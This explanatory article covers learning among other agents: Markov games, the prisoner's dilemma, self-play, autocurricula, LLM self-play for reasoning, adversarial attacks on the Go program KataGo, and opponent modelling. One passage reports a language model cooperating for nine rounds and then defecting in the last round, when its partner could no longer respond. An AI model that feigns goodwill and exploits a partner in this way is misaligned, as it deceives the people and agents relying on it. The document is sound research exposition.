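# How other agents' behaviour serves as feedback and constraint in multi-agent AI systems

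## What changes when an agent learns among other agents

A multi-agent system is an environment in which several agents act. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and may learn from the results. Examples include a poker program, a warehouse robot and software that buys supplies for a company. A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose its actions. An agent's co-players are all the other agents in the same interaction, whether partners or rivals.

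An agent learning among other agents receives social feedback, which is reward or information that reaches it through their behaviour. It also faces social constraints, which are limits that their actions or responses place on what it can profitably do. For example, a seller can ask any price, but buyers' refusals limit which prices are profitable. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The field's basic model has only one learner, but Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that most of its successful applications, including Go, poker and autonomous driving, involve more than one agent.

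### One learner in a fixed environment

In a simple example, a robot carries parcels across a warehouse. At each step the warehouse is in some state, which includes the robot's position and remaining charge. The robot picks an action, the state changes, and the robot receives a reward, such as one point for each delivery. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The robot aims to find a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a point one step later counts for nine tenths of a point now.

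One popular method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of what action a is worth in state s. After every step the learner mixes the old estimate with what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a step size that controls how far one experience moves the estimate. If the states and actions are finite and the step sizes meet certain conditions, the estimates converge to the true values. But the proof assumes that the environment's rules don't change. If a warehouse corridor was quick last week and is slow this week, last week's experience no longer describes the warehouse accurately.

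### Several learners at once

When a second robot is also learning which corridors to use, the quick corridor is quick for the first robot only while the second stays out of it. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called the single-agent view solipsistic because it treats other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman proposed the Markov game as a broader framework.

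A Markov game has a set of agents, a shared set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule and a discount factor. Unlike in the single-agent model, the next state depends on the joint action, which is the list of every agent's actions, and each agent has its own reward function. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes agent i's reward as r(s, **a**), where **a** is the joint action. An agent can therefore take the same action in the same state twice and receive different rewards. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) notes that a Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is an ordinary one-shot game.

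An agent's best policy depends on what the other agents are doing, because rewards depend on the joint action. The policy that earns an agent the most given the others' policies is called a best response. If the other agents never change their policies, finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent problem in which their behaviour is part of the transition rule and the rewards. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent can earn more by changing its policy alone. Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards has at least one Nash equilibrium, and many have several. Some equilibria require an agent to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

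When several agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing because the others are changing their policies. This is called non-stationarity. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a stationary environment, so it no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues report that independent learners, which treat other agents as part of the environment, may never converge. In practice, they sometimes perform well anyway. Some researchers also dispute whether convergence to a Nash equilibrium is the right goal. The classical argument for it assumes that agents can reason about each other's reasoning without limit, which real agents cannot do. The alternative is to look for the learning strategy that does best against a specified class of co-players.

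### The prisoner's dilemma

Two small games illustrate this. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the learner's payoff.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Learner defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point, although mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3.

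When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier moves, so what an action earns depends on the response. The best-known strategy for responding is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It did surprisingly well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran from the late 1970s, according to Runestone Academy's *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments*. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981) used such a tournament to argue that cooperation based on reciprocity can get started among unsociable players and resist invasion once established.

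The arithmetic is short. Take an endless series of rounds with γ = 0.9, and add up the discounted payoffs of three simple policies against three fixed co-players:

| Learner's policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector | Against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 26.3 | 5.3 | 40.5 |

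Constant defection is the best of the three against both unconditional co-players, who do the same thing whatever happens to them, but it comes last against tit-for-tat. The first defection brings 5 and every later one brings 1, for a discounted total of 5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 14, while steady cooperation brings 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Cooperation is a best response to tit-for-tat only if γ is at least 2/3. A learner with a lower γ does better to alternate between defection and cooperation, and one with γ below 1/4 does best to defect every time. Tit-for-tat therefore does little to constrain a co-player unless that co-player cares about later rounds.

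Current language models differ widely in how they respond to a co-player's moves. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. The prompt stated the rules and the full history of play, with neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect". Across the cooperation games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its co-player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. The corresponding rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano were 2.1% and 1.0%.

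As a rough calculation, treat those rates as the chance of cooperation in the next round. A player who defects against a cooperating Claude Opus 4.6 gains 2 points now. If that player then cooperates, its expected payoff in the next round is 0.14 instead of 2.78, so the defection has lost more than it won. Against GPT-5 Nano a defection gains about 1 point and costs about 0.03. The game is the same in both cases and the best response is the opposite. (The figures for the largest models are the less certain ones: those models played each game only once against each fixed strategy.)

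An agent can predict its co-player's next move perfectly and still fail to account for how its own move affects later play. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) had the open model Qwen 3.5-27B play copies of itself in a harsher prisoner's dilemma. The prompt told each copy to expect a co-player that cooperates but retaliates for three rounds if exploited. When the model predicted the co-player's next move and then chose its own, the pair was never on the cooperative path in rounds 190 to 200. One-step reasoning should produce this result, because defecting is the best reply to cooperation if only the current round is considered. When the model instead inferred the co-player's strategy and simulated the rest of the game, the pair was on the cooperative path 99.5% of the time.

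### A coordination game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner knows which move scores higher in the current round, but in a coordination game that depends entirely on what the other player does. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 point if they match and nothing if they do not. If the co-player picks A with probability p, the expected score is p for A and 1 − p for B, so A is better when p is above one half and B is better when it is below. Both players choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B.

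Suppose a Q-learner has a step size of 0.1 and a co-player that has long played A, so that its estimates stand at 1 for A and 0 for B. When the co-player switches to B, each further play of A earns nothing and shrinks the estimate for A by a tenth, to 0.9, then 0.81 and so on. If the learner tries B once in this period, the estimate for B rises to 0.1, but it still takes 22 failures for the estimate for A to fall below that. Until then, the learner is acting on evidence that was sound before the switch. A larger step size would shorten the delay but would make the learner overreact whenever the co-player makes a mistake.

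Faster learning does not always help. Suppose two agents earn a reward only when they choose the same option, and they start on different ones. If each immediately switches to the option the other just played, they swap options every round and never earn anything, even though each is making the best response to the other's last move.

Language models had trouble with a related game, the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Taking turns is a simple and fair solution, but *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 could not match a co-player that alternated. Newer models differ less in coordination than in cooperation, and Affonso measured coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85 across all 25 models.

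### Consequences, information and judgement

In both games, co-players influence the learner by changing the rewards its actions bring. This is also common in everyday life. For example, a driver finds a back street that saves ten minutes, but other drivers find it too, and soon it saves no time. The other drivers have changed the result of taking that street without telling the first driver anything.

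Others' behaviour can also reveal what they know. Someone on the tenth floor who sees open umbrellas in the street below learns that it is raining, even though those umbrellas don't affect how wet anyone else gets. How much an observer should learn depends on the person observed. If the chance of rain is 30%, and a neighbour carries an umbrella on nine out of ten wet days and one out of ten dry days, seeing that neighbour with an umbrella raises the chance of rain to about 79%. If the neighbour carries one every day, the chance stays at 30%. Agents can learn about the world in this way when they see different parts of it, but not in the Markov game defined above, where every agent already sees the whole state.

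Behaviour can also express a judgement. When a passenger takes a phone call in the quiet carriage of a train, for example, other passengers turn and stare. The stares show that they object, but don't make the call harder to hear or give any information about the journey. Such judgements uphold norms, which are patterns of behaviour that a group maintains through approval and disapproval. A Markov game has no separate component for judgements, so a judgement has to be represented as a change in reward (the embarrassment, or a fine) or as an observation that the learner must somehow connect with what it did.

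One action can affect another agent in several ways at once. When a tit-for-tat player defects in reply to a defection, it lowers its co-player's payoff, reveals something about its own policy, and makes the only protest the game allows. A learner that receives only the lower payoff may still adjust correctly without distinguishing these effects.

### What the signals replace, and where they fall short

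To get the same guidance alone, an agent would have to model every other agent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines such a model as a function that takes some of the interaction history and returns a prediction of another agent's next action, goals, beliefs or type. This is called opponent modelling, and the computation it requires grows quickly. If the other agent's behaviour is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, then learning that automaton from observation is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Inferring goals and plans can involve an exponentially growing set of hypotheses. The number of joint actions also rises rapidly with the number of agents, and ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625.

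An independent learner does not model the other agents. In a game with one state and ten agents, it keeps five estimates, one for each of its own actions, and the rewards it receives already include the effect of what the other nine agents did. In the same way, a driver can judge a back street by timing the trip, without a theory of how other drivers behave. An observer on the tenth floor can use a neighbour's umbrella to judge whether it is raining without a rain gauge, though it helps to know something about the neighbour.

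Learning from co-players' behaviour can mislead an agent, because co-players act to pursue their own goals rather than to teach. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer respond. A partner that took the first nine rounds as a sign of goodwill would have drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate observations. Co-players may also be acting on poor evidence, or on the same evidence the learner already has, as when everyone in the street has read the same mistaken forecast.

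An agent's behaviour can also be a plain error. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its co-player cooperated and 22.2% of the time after a defection. Affonso could not determine whether this backward pattern came from the training data or from later tuning. A learner that read such a partner's cooperation as approval would learn to defect. Modelling the other agent does not entirely avoid these difficulties, because models also rest on assumptions. Albrecht and Stone explain that early methods assumed the other agent's behaviour was fixed, and that many methods still assume the modeller knows which facts the other agent's decisions depend on.

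### Learning in context and learning in weights

The Q-learner above learns by updating its stored estimates. Game-playing agents built on neural networks learn in much the same way, by updating their weights, the numerical parameters that determine what the network does. This learning in weights often takes a great many games, frequently through self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself.

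A language-model agent can adapt without any change to its weights. Its context, the text it receives before each choice, contains the record of play so far, and a different record leads to a different choice. Kang's players started afresh in every run, so anything they learned about each other came from that run's transcript. Language-model agents can also detect non-stationarity in other players' behaviour this way. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), the experimenters replaced one fixed strategy with another in the middle of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the language-model players recognised the switch and adapted.

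Researchers only partly understand how a network learns in context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that, for a standard building block of these models, processing an input together with its context is mathematically equivalent to processing the input alone with slightly altered weights, although the stored weights do not change. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared models given the same information in context or through fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights, and found that learning in context can generalise more flexibly.

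The contrast with trained game-players is one of degree. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small sequence models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a wide variety of co-players. These models are networks that take in the whole history of an episode. The agents weren't told whom they faced, but they learned to work it out from the first rounds and to reach a best response within the same 100-round episode. Such an agent learns quickly in context and slowly through changes to its weights, and its co-players affect both.

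An agent loses what it learned in context once the text is gone. The usual remedy, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), is for the program around the model to save notes or summaries and add them to later prompts. But even an accurate record of a co-player can become outdated suddenly if a developer replaces the co-player's model. In Affonso's tests, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, while GPT-5 Nano, from the same company, cooperated 1.5% of the time.

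## Opponents as a source of harder problems

When a co-player changes its policy, some of what a learner knows becomes outdated, but the learner also gets something new to learn. A rival that is also learning keeps changing its policy, which gives the learner a series of tasks that nobody designed.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses the board game Go to illustrate how an opponent makes a problem harder. A lone player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible does best by lining the edge of the board, which takes 72 stones and encloses the other 289 points. Once a learner has found this plan, it has nothing more to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones block black's expansion, and the result is Go, which people have studied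 for thousands of years without exhausting it. On the same board, what black needs to know now depends on what white has learned.

In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks, usually arranged by a researcher, that helps a system learn. Leibo and colleagues call the series an autocurriculum when the learners generate it themselves, because each one's progress changes the task facing the others. To explore, a lone reinforcement learner must sometimes pick actions that look inferior, in case they turn out to be better. An agent with a learning rival encounters unfamiliar situations even if it always picks the action that looks best, because the rival keeps changing which action that is.

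OpenAI gave a well-known demonstration in 2019 with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the search began. OpenAI rewarded the agents only for hiding and seeking, not for using boxes or ramps.

### The self-play loop

Self-play produces an autocurriculum from a single learner. The usual setting is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Training repeats four steps:

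1. Play. The current policy plays a batch of games against an opponent, often an exact copy of itself. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.
2. Update. The learning algorithm makes moves more likely if they came from games that went better than expected, and less likely if the games went worse.
3. Store. Every so often, the program saves a frozen copy of the policy.
4. Choose the next opponent. This can be the newest copy, a random older one, or a draw that favours some copies over others.

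A copy of the learner makes a good training opponent because it is about as strong as the learner. Against an opponent that always wins, every game scores −1, so the scores don't distinguish the learner's better moves from its worse ones. Results carry the most information when the learner wins about half the time. A copy also shares the learner's habits. Once the policy has learned to exploit one of its own errors, the copy can exploit it too, and the learner starts losing games because of that error.

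DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), the most famous case, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It used a look-ahead search to find better moves than its neural network would have picked alone, then trained the network on the resulting games.

In self-play, the score does not show whether the players are improving, because their scores add up to zero in every game, whether they are beginners or champions. Researchers therefore need another measure, but the obvious one, whether the new version beats the old one, can be very misleading.

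### Cycling and forgetting

Suppose an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. The best response is to always play paper, the best response to that is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Each new policy beats the previous one in every game, but after three rounds of training the agent is always playing rock again.

Forgetting can have the same effect in games where strategies rank more clearly from weak to strong. Suppose a chess program that trains against copies of itself learns to punish a reckless opening. The copies stop playing that opening, so the program gets no more practice against it and loses the skill over many thousands of games. The opening then starts winning again, and the program has to relearn how to beat it. Forgetting is not always harmful, though. Leibo and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rediscovered several standard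 corner sequences from human Go and later dropped some of them for new variations, presumably because the new ones were better.

The usual remedy is to keep old policies and go on playing against them. An algorithm from 2017, policy-space response oracles, does this systematically. It keeps a pool of policies, plays them against each other and records the average results in a table. It then treats the table as a small game in which each player picks a policy from the pool, and works out a Nash equilibrium of that game, which is usually a mixture of several policies. Next it trains a new policy as a best response to the mixture, adds it to the pool and starts again. (The "oracle" is whatever training method supplies the best response.) In rock-paper-scissors, with always-rock as the first policy, it runs like this:

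| Policies in the pool | Equilibrium mixture | Best response to the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock every time | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Paper every time | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing scores above 0 |

The first two rounds are the same as before. In the third, rock is still in the pool, so the algorithm has to deal with all three moves, and it settles on a mixture that no opponent can exploit. If the pool held only the two newest policies, the cycle would return. Scissors beats paper, so the mixture would be all scissors, the best response would be rock, and so on.

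How a learner weights its past opponents also matters. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to an even mixture of rock and paper is paper again, which scores 0.5 on average, while scissors scores 0. A learner that samples its past opponents evenly can therefore spend a long time training against opponents it already beats.

The drawback is the amount of computation required. A best response in rock-paper-scissors is easy to work out, but finding one in Go takes a whole training run, and a pool of 100 policies has 4,950 pairings to play out. Many successful systems use a looser method and play against as large and varied a set of older policies as their computing resources allow, which can also help agents learn to cooperate.

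### Language models at the card table

Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at reasoning, but it usually requires people to collect problems with checkable answers. A game's outcome provides the reward automatically. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether self-play on simple games could also improve reasoning. One model played both sides of three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a betting game with three cards) and a negotiation in which players trade resources and can refuse each other's offers. Training ran for 400 steps with 128 samples in each. The team then tested the model on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, and compared it with a copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

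| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Gains of about ten points are striking because the games contained no mathematics problems. The models that gained this much were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little further training. The two models that developers had already tuned gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

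In many games one seat has an advantage, and a model trained without accounting for this will have its moves reinforced for wins that were due to its seat. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average score for each seat in each game and subtracts it from the result before updating the model. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win from that seat counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. The second player then averages −0.4, so a win counts as 1.4 and a loss as −0.6. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%.

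To test whether it mattered that the opponent kept improving, Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against random opponents collapsed. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner won no games at step 16 and 62.5% of them by step 384, but its progress on reasoning levelled off. The self-play model won between 50% and 53% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. The team takes this as a sign of a steady challenge, but an agent that cycled through the same strategies without getting better could produce the same figure. Better evidence comes from the benchmarks, where the self-play model scored higher than every model trained against a fixed opponent.

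Two of the results suggest that ever harder opponents do not explain the whole gain. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought the smaller Qwen model to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games, yet the game is so small that its equilibria can fit on a page, so it cannot supply new difficulties for long. On six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model averaged a 59.5% win rate, barely ahead of the 57.6% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Self-play may mostly bring out habits that the base model already had, such as working through a problem case by case.

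### A larger supply of games

If a model has nothing more to learn from three small games, adding more games should help. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write them. One model describes a new game in words, and another writes only the code that determines which moves are legal, what happens next and who has won. A fixed template handles the rewards and the hidden information, so faulty code cannot cause points to be awarded at random. A model from a different family then writes the same game from the same description without seeing the first version. The system plays both versions from the same random seeds and discards the game if the results ever differ. This produced 26 new games and, counting the three from SPIRAL, 336 variants with different rules, board sizes or notation.

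In the headline result, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9, but the first 17 points of that gain came from distillation, in which the model imitated the larger Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself. Self-play by the small model then added 2.4 points. It added between 0.3 and 2.8 points on the three other models.

When Li and colleagues removed the larger model's written reasoning and kept only its actions, the score fell to 28.8, well below where it started, so imitating the moves was not enough. With the number of recorded games held fixed, increasing the variety from four families of games to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. The same quantity of the larger model's work on ordinary reasoning problems gave 60.8, compared with 62.5 for the new games, although ordinary problems worked better by 5.8 points for one of the four models, Mistral-Nemo.

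A large collection also makes the seat averages harder to estimate, because each variant is played only a few times. GameSmith combines the average from other plays of the same game in the current batch with a prediction from the game's features. With five plays per game, it weights the two equally. If the other four plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the expected score is 0.3, and a win counts as 0.7 before a further adjustment for the position. On the same games, SPIRAL's simpler average added only 0.2 points.

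### What self-play adds to a base model

A model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems or because it more reliably finds solutions it used to find occasionally. One way to separate the two is to allow many attempts and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises its success rate from 5% to 50% therefore greatly improves its expected score with one attempt but barely changes it with 100.

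Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model invents coding problems and learns to solve them. The self-play model did better than its base model with few attempts, but the base model did slightly better with many, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also give a formal argument that self-play cannot reach solutions to which the base model assigns no probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, since a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, but in practice training cannot reward a solution the model never produces. The experiments covered only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the second role was a problem-setter instead of a rival in a game, so the results are only indirect evidence about SPIRAL.

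A problem-setter that shares the solver's weights also shares its knowledge, so its questions cannot cover anything the solver has never encountered. If its answer key is wrong, the solver learns the error. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the setter a document that the solver cannot see. The setter draws both the question and the answer from the document, and its reward is highest when the solver gets half of its attempts right. With eight attempts, the reward is 1 for four correct answers, 0.37 for one, and 0.04 for none or all eight.

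SPICE also offers a cleaner test of progress than a win rate against oneself, because the experimenters froze one side at a time. The accuracy of a solver frozen at step 200 fell from 55% to 35% as it faced questions from later setters. Later solvers improved from 55% to 85% against the setter frozen at step 200, so both roles had improved. Overall gains ranged from 5.7 to 11.9 points across four base models. The half-right target may explain little of this gain, since Chae and colleagues tried a similar target on the Absolute Zero Reasoner and lost 2% in accuracy.

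In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the setter writes interactive environments as computer programs, each with a hint. Its reward is the solver's score with the hint minus the solver's score without it. The setter earns nothing for an impossible task, because the hint doesn't help, or for a trivial one, because the solver doesn't need the hint. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat the strongest fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight benchmarks.

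### Mistakes that no opponent exploits

An opponent corrects only the mistakes it exploits. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent whose opponents play only rock and paper can always play paper and never lose, so more practice against them will not reveal that paper loses to scissors. The danger is greater in self-play, because the opponent tends to have the same blind spots as the learner.

In the classic example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary learned from its own side of the games and, when planning ahead, could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would reply. Because the frozen copy never changed, this was an ordinary search for a best response.

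The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring in turn. KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring but doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, yet amateurs easily beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs, and a human expert learned to carry it out without a computer.

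The defences have had mixed results. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with such rings to start a small fraction of the program's self-play games, and it soon stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved program and against two defences of their own. In the table, visits measure how much the defending program searched before each move; 64 is enough for superhuman play.

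| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 91% | 512 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence (another adversary) | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer in place of a convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

The adversary in the first row found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. All the other adversaries used variations on the ring.

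The nine-round defence comes closest to keeping old opponents in the pool. In each round the defender trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the defender. The final defender beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, so it had kept what it learned against them. Yet a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games. The defence worked better with more search, and the same adversary won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits per move. Human players find the different rings similar and equally easy to handle, but the network seems to have learned them one by one.

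Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays an equal opponent may never need to examine such positions. The transformer result supports them by ruling out one other explanation, that convolutional networks judge groups of stones too locally, but it does not rule out a weakness of neural networks in general. The direct test, which they suggest but did not run, would be to train a strong Go program with policy-space response oracles or another population method and then attack it.

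They are more optimistic about known attacks. Defending against a fixed attack takes little computing, and in the nine-round experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. A large enough collection of attacks might therefore be sufficient, if someone can find them with little computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate method, MADRID, which searches, without training an adversary, for situations where a trained agent goes wrong.

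KataGo has since moved to transformers, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. This improves ordinary play, but the earlier trouble lay outside ordinary play. KataGo can still lose ordinary games too. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone head start and a limit of 20 seconds on each of KataGo's moves. The deciding game was a quiet contest over territory and did not involve a ring.

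## Predicting what other agents will do

Few agents can query a co-player's network, as the adversary did with KataGo's, so most have to predict what their co-players will do from observed behaviour. The main methods of opponent modelling differ in their inputs and outputs.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | The co-player's past actions, sometimes sorted by situation | A probability for each possible next action |
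| Bayesian inference over types | Past actions, a list of possible policies and a starting probability for each | An updated probability for each policy, and a prediction based on them |
| Learned representation | Past observations of the co-player, fed into a neural network | Internal numbers that help the agent's own network choose an action |
| Recursive reasoning | Past actions, both players' payoffs and an assumption about how the co-player reasons | The action that would suit the co-player best, given what it expects |

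### Counting past actions

The simplest method, fictitious play, dates from 1951. The agent counts how often its co-player has chosen each action, treats the frequencies as probabilities and plays a best response to them. If a co-player in the coordination game has chosen A in seven rounds out of ten, the agent predicts A with probability 0.7 and plays A.

A plain count of another agent's moves misses any pattern that depends on circumstances. If an agent in the prisoner's dilemma alternates between cooperation and defection against tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat cooperates half the time, so the count gives even odds every round. If the agent instead keeps separate counts for rounds after its own cooperation and rounds after its own defection, it predicts every move correctly.

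It is hard to decide how much history to use when sorting another agent's past actions. A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so an agent that sorts by the last five rounds needs 4⁵ = 1,024 separate counts, most of which will stay at zero for a long time. Albrecht and Stone describe a method that tries histories of different lengths and uses the shortest one that predicts about as well as the longest.

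### Bayesian inference over types

An agent can learn faster if it already has some idea of the policies other agents might follow. In type-based reasoning, it starts with a list of complete policies, called types, and a probability for each. The types can come from a human expert, earlier interactions or recorded data. After every action by the co-player, the agent updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have taken that action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

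Suppose a co-player is either a reliable cooperator, which always cooperates, or a random player, which cooperates half the time. The two are equally likely at first. The co-player then cooperates three times in a row. A reliable cooperator does this with probability 1 and a random player with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so

P(reliable | three cooperative moves) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/8) = 8/9

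The agent now expects cooperation in the next round with probability 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or about 94%.

If a reliable cooperator is assumed never to defect, a single defection reduces the probability of that type to zero, and later cooperation cannot raise it. Allowing for mistakes is safer. If the reliable type cooperates 99% of the time, three cooperative moves bring its probability to 89%, one defection cuts it to 13%, and three more cooperative moves raise it to 55%.

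### When the list is wrong or the co-player changes

Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list with each other. Suppose the co-player in fact cooperates at random 80% of the time. Its first defection rules out the type that always cooperates. The agent then becomes certain that it faces a player who cooperates half the time, and no number of further moves will change that belief.

One remedy is to test the surviving type against the other player's past moves. A player who cooperates half the time should do so about 50 times in 100 moves, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 80 is six standard deviations too high, so the agent can reject the type and go back to counting, or use a cautious default policy. But Albrecht and Stone report that in a pursuit game on a grid, an agent could perform well even when its list contained only types similar to the true ones.

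Leaving a type out of an agent's model of its co-players can do the most harm when the evidence looks strongest. Suppose a co-player cooperates nine times and then defects, a more clear-cut version of what Gemini 3 Pro did in the ten-round games. Before the defection, the agent's odds in favour of a reliable cooperator are 512 to 1, and it expects cooperation in the tenth round with probability 99.9%.

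Co-players that change their policies cause a similar problem. If a co-player cooperates for 100 rounds and then defects in every round, a counting agent's estimate of cooperation takes another 100 rounds to fall to one half. The usual remedy is to give older observations less weight. If each new round multiplies the weight of all earlier rounds by 0.9, the estimate falls below one half after seven defections. However, this weighting also makes the estimate noisier. Against a co-player that cooperates at random half the time, the typical error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for a plain count of 100 rounds.

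Kang applied the same remedy to language models through an instruction. The model had to pick its opponent's strategy from a fixed list of labels, and the instruction was to give recent rounds more weight in case the strategy had changed.

### Learned representations

A neural network can learn which information about a co-player matters without being given a list of player types. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) describes an early example, built for a simple soccer game on a 6-by-9 grid. The opponent followed fixed rules but chose at random before each game whether to attack or defend. One network took in the positions on the field. A second turned facts about the opponent, such as its latest move and how often it had won the ball, into a set of internal numbers called a representation. In the more elaborate design, several "expert"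 networks each estimated the value of every action, and the representation determined how much weight each expert received.

The baseline was an ordinary Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-values described earlier. It treated the opponent as part of the environment. The specialists in the table are Q-networks each trained against only one kind of opponent.

| Agent | Average reward against attackers | Average reward against defenders |
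|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-network | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| Network with opponent representation and experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |
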